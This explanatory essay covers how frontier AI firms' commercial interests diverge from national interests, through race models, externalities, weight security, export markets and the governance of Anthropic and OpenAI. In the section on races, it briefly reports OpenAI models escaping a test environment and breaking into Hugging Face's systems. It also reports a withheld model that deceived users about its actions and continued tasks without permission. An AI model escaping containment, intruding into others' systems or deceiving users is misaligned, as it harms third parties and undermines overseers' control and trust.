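# Corporate and national interests in frontier AI: where they conflict and how governments and firms have tried to align them

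## Frontier AI firms, states and their interests

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do almost all of that work. Governments want the models for defence, intelligence and economic growth, and the public bears much of the harm if a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's records or fails in a way its maker did not foresee. A company and its country may therefore want different things from the same model. Governments and firms have tried to align these aims through measures including company charters, public promises, contracts, licences, export limits and government shareholdings. Some American politicians have also raised the possibility of state ownership.

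### Who builds frontier AI

At the end of 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Former leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, and its Claude models now compete directly with OpenAI's. Meta and the rocket company SpaceX also have AI businesses, while Amazon and Microsoft run many of the data centres that other firms' models depend on. China's developers include DeepSeek. Industry accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones.

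The Manhattan Project was the US government's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The government set its goal, paid for it and owned the result, so officials who later debated using the bomb did not need a supplier's consent. Private firms, by contrast, developed frontier AI with capital they raised themselves, and they sell much the same product to banks, students and armies. Railways, steel and telecommunications, which Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) cites as precedents, are closer to frontier AI because private companies owned them and the American state came to depend on them for its security.

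### How the firms pay for it

The main cost of frontier AI is computing power, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or roughly 36-fold in three years.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can draw on older businesses such as advertising, shopping and office software. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that together they expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, some of it unrelated to AI. Even these firms are under financial strain. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

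Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business to fund them and rely on investors. In November 2026 Anthropic became the first major AI lab to sell its shares to the public, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) described the sale as a record for money raised. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Roughly $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price, bringing the total to $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing figures (2026). All seven make chips or memory or rent out computing power, so some of the money will probably return to them as sales. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, according to AP's *Anthropic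 Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026).

The offering price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that leases and other deals commit the company to $900 billion of future spending on infrastructure and computing power, with $70 billion of it due within twelve months. Drawing on the company's October prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put its cash on hand at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. With the proceeds of the November sales, Anthropic has about $249 billion before fees, a little over a quarter of what it has promised to spend. The rest must come from customers, lenders or new shareholders.

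Whether the company is profitable depends on the measure. Ortutay calls it unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Mowshowitz calls it profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and attributes an $80 billion paper loss to the rising value of notes that investors were to exchange for shares.

OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reportedly another $11 billion in November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, while its commitments for chips and data centres exceed $665 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, and it lost $13.5 billion on operations in its latest reported quarter (Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out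 Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). OpenAI therefore needs large sales soon, whatever else its managers care about.

Chinese developers rely far more on state funding than American ones do. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to AI Index figures that Quartz summarised. This gap overstates the American lead, because China's state-backed investment funds, known as government guidance funds, have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000.

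### What firms and states need from each other

A government that wants a frontier model cannot quickly build one. AI firms employ the researchers, own the models and know the most about what those models can do. They have also bought or rented the chips, but they depend on others to make them. Stanford HAI found that a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips behind almost all AI computing power. No AI company can defend Taiwan, so the firms rely partly on states to protect their chip supply.

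Governments can use the law to act quickly against AI firms. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, and the company took both offline (Fortune, 2026). Governments also decide whether a data centre gets a building permit and a grid connection. Several governments with different voters share these decisions. Texas and Georgia had offered incentives for data centres, but in November 2026 both elected governors who had vowed to stop new construction, Ortutay noted.

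Firms find it harder to bargain over government intelligence. Commenting on the June restriction, Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, officials gave no evidence or specifics. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction but could hardly rebut evidence it had not seen.

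Governments also matter to AI firms financially, because agencies are large customers and their approval can reassure other buyers. According to the Cairo Review, American labs need Washington's help to gain access to foreign markets, and in return Washington wants the best models running inside its own secure systems, under conditions it can shape.

Governments and frontier AI firms depend on each other, but they can hurt each other at different speeds. A government can cut off a firm's sales overnight, but it cannot get a better model just by ordering one. Beijing has far stronger means of compelling its companies than Washington does, but The Cairo Review argues that Beijing faces the same limit, because a heavy-handed takeover could drive away the engineers who make a lab valuable.

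### Corporate interest and national interest

Corporate interest here means the profit, market position and, in some firms, stated mission that owners and managers pursue. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a purpose written into its charter, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Those aims can conflict. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot and stock analysts mark Anthropic down as too slow and too safe, even if the company believes it was right to wait.

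Firms' interests also differ from one another. According to The Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud division alerted US officials to the possible weakness in Fable 5, so the episode did not set industry as a whole against government.

The national interest is the security and welfare of a country's people, which is not necessarily what the government of the day wants. An elected government has a strong claim to interpret the national interest, because voters can remove it and it has access to secret information. Its judgement is good evidence of what the national interest is, but the government can be mistaken, or can be trying to win an election or help a friend. If the national interest meant whatever the government wanted, no government could act against it, even by starting a disastrous war.

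Parts of the same government can also act inconsistently. In early 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Government lawyers told a court that the firm posed an "unacceptable risk to national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. By June, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to reports cited by The Cairo Review.

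Humanity's interests are broader than any one nation's. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", a phrase that does not give Americans priority. A model that gives one country a military lead might make its people safer and everyone else less safe. It might also fail to make that country safer, and The Cairo Review warns that American efforts to hold China back could leave both countries less secure.

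As consumers, the public wants capable models now and at a low price. These gains are only part of national welfare. A programmer who lost access to Fable 5 in June was worse off as a customer, but she may have been safer as a citizen, depending on how serious the weakness was.

### Three terms from economics

An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people other than the one who makes it. A bar that plays loud music until two in the morning makes money while its neighbours lose sleep. Similarly, a company that sells an AI model useful to hackers collects the subscription fees, while others pay to repair the damage.

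An incomplete contract does not cover every possible situation. For example, a builder hired to fit a kitchen for a fixed price may lift the floor and find rotten joists, which the contract does not mention. Contracts for AI have more of these gaps than most, because neither the buyer nor the seller knows what next year's model will be able to do.

A residual control right is the right to decide whatever a contract or law leaves open. If a tenant wants to put solar panels on the roof and neither the lease nor the law covers it, the landlord decides, because the landlord owns the roof. Ownership settles less for a frontier model, because a cloud provider may host the developer's model and the government has legal powers over both companies. In the Fable 5 episode, it was unclear who had the authority to delay or restrict a release, and The Cairo Review concludes that labs, cloud providers,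 intelligence agencies and the White House improvised a process.

### Conflicts of interest and quarrels over who decides

To understand why a firm and a government clash, it helps to imagine that they agree on all the facts and ask which outcome each would then prefer. If they would still prefer different outcomes, their interests conflict. If they would prefer the same outcome but keep arguing, the dispute is about who decides. If the clash would disappear, they disagreed only about the facts. Three invented cases show how this works.

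In the first, a firm can sell its best model to a rival state's security ministry at a profit of $2 billion. Everyone involved agrees that there is a one-in-five chance the ministry will use the model to attack the home country's power grid, at a cost of $50 billion. The expected harm is therefore $10 billion, almost none of which the firm would pay. The sale is worth $2 billion to the firm. The country shares in that profit through wages, taxes and dividends, but still faces an expected loss of at least $8 billion. The interests conflict because of this externality, and they would conflict even if the firm fully accepted the government's right to forbid the sale. If officials instead believed that selling would keep the rival dependent on the home country's technology and so make an attack less likely, the argument would be about the one-in-five figure, which is a question of fact.

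In the second case, an army buys a model for planning supplies. The contract does not mention weapons that choose their own targets. The army's lawyers consider such weapons lawful, but the firm thinks the model is too unreliable to control them and refuses to allow that use. The generals privately agree about the model and have no plan to use it that way, but they will not let a supplier veto a lawful operation. Neither side wants the model used in such weapons next year. They are fighting over the residual control right, which is the right to decide what happens in situations the contract does not cover. Built In and The Cairo Review both interpret Anthropic's real dispute with the Pentagon in roughly this way.

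The second case becomes a conflict of interests if the model becomes reliable, soldiers are dying because they don't have it, and the firm still refuses because the work would upset its commercial customers. The firm is then protecting its sales at the country's expense. The two versions could look identical to outsiders, since the firm refuses in both and might give the same public explanation.

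In the third case, a firm releases a model that makes it much easier to design a dangerous virus. The government welcomes the launch because the firm's rising share price lifts the stock market and an election is four months away. Both want the release, and neither disputes that the decision belongs to the firm. Unless the model's benefits to the public outweigh the danger, the corporate and national interests conflict even though the firm and the government agree. A government veto over releases would not help, because this government would not use it.

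## Why a firm's interests diverge from its country's

A frontier AI firm can harm its country without breaking the law or intending harm, because companies ordinarily weigh only their own gains and costs.

### Harm that falls on others

Suppose a firm has built a model and can release it now or spend several months making it safe. Early release gains the firm $2 billion but carries a 1% chance of a disaster, such as a long failure of the power grid, that would cost society $1 trillion. The firm would bear 10% of that loss, or $100 billion, through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. Its expected cost is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. That is half of what it gains, so it releases the model early. Society's expected cost is $10 billion, which leaves it $8 billion worse off on average even after counting the firm's gain.

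The firm waits only if its expected loss, spL, exceeds the gain from early release, G. To make the right choice, it must therefore bear more than G/(pL) = 20% of the loss, but not all of it. Whether its interests conflict with society's also depends on p, the probability of the loss. If the firm's share, s, is 10%, both gain from early release when p is below G/L = 0.2%, and both do better to wait when p is above G/(sL) = 2%. Their interests conflict only when p is between those two figures.

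These results assume that the firm's gain, G, is also a gain to society, and society's only one. If the firm merely takes $2 billion of business from a rival, society gains nothing from the early release and has more reason to want a delay. If users get benefits worth over $8 billion more than they pay, early release is better for society despite the danger. The example also assumes that waiting removes the danger completely, and that a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion is no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion, though many people would pay more than $10 billion to avoid that risk. It also assumes that the firm can pay its share of the damage. That share, 20%, is $200 billion, and a company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion.

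The risk to its reputation may bring the firm's interests much closer to the country's. The firm will wait if it expects a disaster to cost it more than $200 billion. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 16% fall would be a loss of about $200 billion, and a company that had caused a trillion-dollar disaster would probably lose more. On these numbers, a very valuable firm has reason to wait even if no court fines it.

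But outsiders must be able to trace the harm to the firm, and a hacker has no reason to disclose which AI model he used. In the mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers discover a firm's neglect of safety only with some probability, and abandon its products if they do. If the chance of discovery is one in two, the loss needed to deter the firm in the release example doubles to $400 billion. Customers also need a safer supplier to switch to.

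Some customers demand safety before anything goes wrong. How much they demand depends on who they are, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its researchers, who interviewed dozens of people in companies, investment firms and government, expect large businesses to buy cautiously because a faulty model could expose them to lawsuits. Consumers worry about their own data but have little reason to care whether their chatbot makes the national grid easier to attack. Governments want reliability even more than businesses do, and they bear more of the losses from a catastrophe. When a firm keeps a model for its own use, there are no outside customers to demand that it be safe.

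CNAS reports that AI insiders expect businesses to become the largest market for AI. Because businesses are cautious buyers, this could lead developers to compete on safety. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI expects them to provide about 40% of its revenue by 2030. But businesses have trouble acting on their caution, because the "model cards" that describe a model's tests and risks use different formats and are written mainly for specialists. Businesses are also cautious mainly about risks to themselves. A hospital will pay for a model that doesn't leak its patients' records, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a criminal from using the same model against someone else.

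### Races between firms

A firm that would rather wait may still release early if it expects a rival to release first, because waiting would cost it the $2 billion without removing the danger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does. The winner's safety level is its probability of success, and if it fails, it causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who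 wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with losing to a rival, is worth e times the safety level. But the team also becomes ε more likely to cause a disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams n and the enmity e, or zero if μ is at least en.

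Knowledge of capabilities makes matters worse. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. A leader with a close rival can afford almost no precautions. For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
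| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When μ and e are both low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The model has no customers, courts or governments, and it leaves out the public's losses. Its teams choose once, while real firms release models every few months. It assumes that a single winner takes the whole prize and that only the winner can cause a disaster, but real firms share the market, and a firm in second place can still do harm. An enmity of 1 is also implausible for most commercial competitors. Halving it cuts the five-team figures to 20%, 44% and 45%.

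Rivals that can observe and respond to each other may hold back without being told to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms face some chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When that danger is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can be sustained, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can slow down in their own interest.

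Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Knowledge is dangerous in the 2013 model because the teams move only once, so a leader that learns a rival is close cuts its precautions. In a continuing race, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond, which gives both a reason to hold back. But the firms restrain themselves only to protect their profits, so they may keep racing when the danger is small for them but large for the public.

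*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of the race between labs from the effect of harm that falls on others. In its example, three labs progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the share of computing power each lab spent on making models more capable, it would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. When the effect of the race is removed first and the effect of harm to others second, the race accounts for over 90% of the difference. Averaged over both orders of removal, the race's share is 65%, or 44% if the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%.

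These percentages illustrate an argument and do not measure the real industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set how strongly the labs compete so that they would race at the assumed speed. In the paper's model, if one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the public gets much less protection than it would from a common rule.

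Racing can encourage recklessness even when a firm bears all the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this using the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). In each round, two companies choose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5, and the company furthest ahead at the end wins the prize. Unsafe steps put only the company's own winnings at risk. Two companies that always play safe would average 59 points each. A company that always plays unsafe against a safe rival would average 121.6 points if it avoids a setback. Safe play by both is therefore stable only if the chance of a setback is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51.5%. In the experiment, the players who turned to unsafe steps were those who had fallen behind.

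Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that real firms feel similar pressure. In July its models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

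The emails are good evidence that a release date influenced a safety decision, but weaker evidence that competition caused the break-in. Companies without close rivals also set deadlines, and better monitoring might not have stopped the models.

OpenAI later showed that a firm in a race may still slow down or withhold a model. In August it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. In September it paused training of its most advanced models and then withheld one called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor, and it continued tasks without asking permission. Zeff (2026),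 in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called the decision to withhold the model rare for a major developer.

This counts against the idea that competitive pressure always prevails, but it doesn't show that OpenAI put the public first. The company made the announcement after a summer of incidents across the industry and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. In the release example, the scandal had probably raised s. Customers also dislike a model that lies about its work, so OpenAI would have borne much of the harm from this fault itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has joined other industry leaders in calling for a general slowdown, as a firm would if it wanted to slow down but feared doing so alone.

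### Private knowledge of risks

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about what its models can do, but it has reasons to withhold bad news, since disclosure can delay a release, alarm customers and help rivals. In the release example, the firm might estimate from its tests that p is 1%, while regulators, who have not seen the tests, believe it is 0.1%. The regulators would then estimate the expected harm at $1 billion, less than the $2 billion gain, and see no reason to object.

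The gap is widest for models that a firm uses only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) predicted that developers would increasingly keep their strongest models to themselves, because these could speed up research on the next generation. Outside researchers cannot test such models without access, and unreleased models can still cause harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, acknowledged that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models improve.

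OpenAI has nevertheless disclosed some of its own problems. In September it reported six more incidents of unexpected or worrying behaviour under a new reporting framework, according to The New York Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). It also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). These steps weaken the claim that firms always hide what they know. But OpenAI chose which groups to let in, which shows how far the public depends on a firm's consent for outside scrutiny.

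Employees are another check. They measure the risks, and a disaster would harm them and their families too. After the July attack, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. But speaking up can be risky. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. The three said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information. According to NPR, the three warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from raising concerns.

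### Security against foreign theft

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files that a thief can copy. After a theft, the firm still has a copy and can keep selling the model. It loses business if the thief competes with it, but its country may lose a military advantage.

A firm can spend too little on security because a theft would cost it less than it would cost the country as a whole. Suppose better protection costs $300 million and lowers the chance of a theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the firm $4 billion and the country as a whole $40 billion, the protection is worth $200 million to the firm and $2 billion to the country. The firm doesn't buy it, although the country would be $1.7 billion better off if it did.

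The firm's reason to guard a particular model also fades quickly. CNAS notes that a leading model earns money for only a short time, because a better model and a free one of similar quality appear within months. A foreign intelligence service might find the old model useful for much longer.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The paper describes state threats that no single company can handle, and recommends that governments share secret intelligence with developers and invest in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. Three of its authors could profit from this advice because they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers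 and governments. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, had independent reviewers look for bias.

There is also evidence of neglect at OpenAI. Independent researchers found several security flaws there, and the company at first dismissed their reports, according to The New York Times. Such flaws endanger OpenAI's business as well as the country, so haste or carelessness may explain its response better than a calculation about who would bear the loss.

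Firms do fight theft when it creates a competitor. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. CNAS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in breach of their terms of service, and that all three are trying to stop it. Stopping it serves both the firms' commercial interest and Washington's wish to stay ahead of China. These interests are more likely to diverge when the thief wants a model for spying or war and never offers it for sale.

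### Foreign markets

A foreign sale brings a firm revenue even if it strengthens a rival state. CNAS finds this conflict clearest among companies that make chips or build data centres. Demand for their products is growing quickly outside the United States, and data-centre companies look for countries with cheap energy and easy permits. The computing power that chip and data-centre companies supply can help foreign developers catch up with American ones. Sales of advanced chips to China are the most disputed case.

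Refusing to sell can also harm the national interest. Countries that cannot buy American technology may turn to Chinese suppliers, as many did when they bought 5G networks from Huawei. CNAS therefore favours building American AI infrastructure outside China, provided the buyers meet security standards and limit Chinese access. The US government has agreed to partner with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on very large data centres, but progress has been slow.

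If a buyer could get something equally good elsewhere, refusing to sell costs the firm money and does little to protect the country. But a firm that wants to make a sale has an incentive to claim that a competitor would otherwise fill the order, so a government needs its own information about foreign suppliers.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A government will hesitate to punish a company it cannot do without, or to let it fail. Three American developers lead the market for frontier models. Nvidia designs most of the advanced AI chips, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have about two-thirds of the world market for cloud computing, according to CNAS.

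Expecting the government to absorb losses can make a company less careful. If the firm in the release example expects the government to absorb half of its losses, s falls from 10% to 5% and its expected cost falls from $1 billion to $500 million. The companies' finances are also linked. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI under deals that commit OpenAI to buying Nvidia's chips. CNAS warns that trouble at one company could spread quickly to others, which would strengthen the case for a rescue. This is plausible, but CNAS does not present it as a proven effect.

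Competition may limit the danger. CNAS cites an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hold about 30% of the model market and are priced at roughly a tenth of closed ones. A government could use them for much of its routine work.

Having few suppliers can also make a dangerous technology easier to control. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, and gave access only to approved users who would use it to strengthen their defences. Withholding it would have achieved little if a dozen other firms had been selling similar models. Fewer teams also usually mean less danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A government that helped new developers enter the market could reduce its dependence on a few suppliers but also intensify the race.

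### When the state wants fewer limits than the firm

Sometimes the firm is more cautious than the government. According to CNAS, governments may press developers to relax safeguards for military and police work, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The firm's caution may still be bad for its country. For example, a firm might stand to earn $200 million from the army by dropping a safeguard, but lose $500 million in sales to customers who object. It would refuse even if the change would give the country $3 billion worth of extra security, because that benefit would go to others. A firm might ignore harm to others for the same reason.

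The same refusal could protect the country if the government wanted to use the model against its own citizens. CNAS warns that powerful AI could let governments intrude on privacy far more than before, with serious consequences for democracy. A government that asks for fewer limits may therefore be serving or damaging the national interest, depending on how it plans to use the model.

Rivalry with other states can also make a government less cautious than its firms. CNAS names three American interests: preventing misuse, keeping AI under control and staying ahead of China. A government that pursues the lead too hard could neglect the other two, but it could lose the lead if it paused for long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results on racing and restraint might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies.

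In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI, and the leaders of several rival firms soon backed him. Their support is some evidence that these firms take the danger from AI seriously, because slower progress could cost them sales. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warned government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. The leading firms would give up less under a slowdown that also kept newcomers out.

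## Company charters and lobbying

Firms can narrow the gap between their own interests and their country's without waiting for new laws. A firm can bind its own conduct through its charter, the document that sets out its purpose and who controls it. It can also lobby officials and legislators to change what the state asks of it. Lobbying may improve the rules, because firms know the technology, or it may just move them towards what the firms already wanted.

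### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations.

A public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom to turn down money. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed that objection against the price.

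A small concern for the public can change a company's decision. In the earlier release example, the firm gains $2 billion by releasing a model early, at an expected cost of $1 billion to itself and $9 billion to everyone else. Directors who consider only the firm's money will release it early, but they will wait if they give other people's losses more than one-ninth of the weight they give the firm's own.

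The public cannot sue to make directors do this. Anthropic explains in its account of its governance that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Delaware lets shareholders sue over the balancing duty if together they hold 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% of the company would have cost about $30 billion, while $2 million would have bought roughly 24,000 shares. The listing therefore meant that a campaigning charity could afford the stake needed to sue. Winning would still be hard, because courts generally defer to a board's judgement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). There is also little experience to go on, since the few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller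 than Anthropic or OpenAI, as Ortutay notes.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic thought the legal form was too weak on its own, because it permits directors to consider the public but gives them no incentive to do so. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect some of the directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees now choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023). In April 2026 the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined it.

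That majority depends on one director whom the trust cannot appoint or remove alone. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The trust can therefore dismiss only three directors on its own, one short of a majority. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which gives them control of the three shareholder seats. Neither the trust nor the founders can replace most of the board without the other's help.

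Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust's own powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the board or start replacing directors, but the model might launch before they finished. Even the board's role is uncertain. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to leave such a decision to the board.

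Going public did not give outside investors control. The founders' single special share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote however many ordinary shares the company sells. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but that their shares carry no general vote. Other shareholders gain influence if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote. Popular AI reports that the founders' votes are then generally split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders.

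Investors can still pressure Anthropic by selling their shares or refusing to buy more. The company cannot ignore them because it has promised to spend far more on computing power than it has in cash. However, Gadinis expects a listed company to disclose more, which would help outsiders judge whether it keeps its promises. On the day of the listing, Amodei said an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic has not been public long enough to show whether that focus will last when it costs shareholders money.

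### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Employees revolted and investors demanded his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. The directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, but without him they could not keep the staff and money the company needed.

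OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which received a 26% stake. OpenAI's commitments appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

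The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is stricter than the usual duty to balance the two. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

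OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general requires the company to give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can use that time to investigate, but the memorandum does not give him a veto. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and in OpenAI's case the beneficiaries are all of humanity. Morley and colleagues describe no public official with a similar role at Anthropic, where the company and certain large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms.

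Private enforcement has failed so far. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo OpenAI's conversion. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had sued too late (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), so the ruling did not settle whether his claims were valid.

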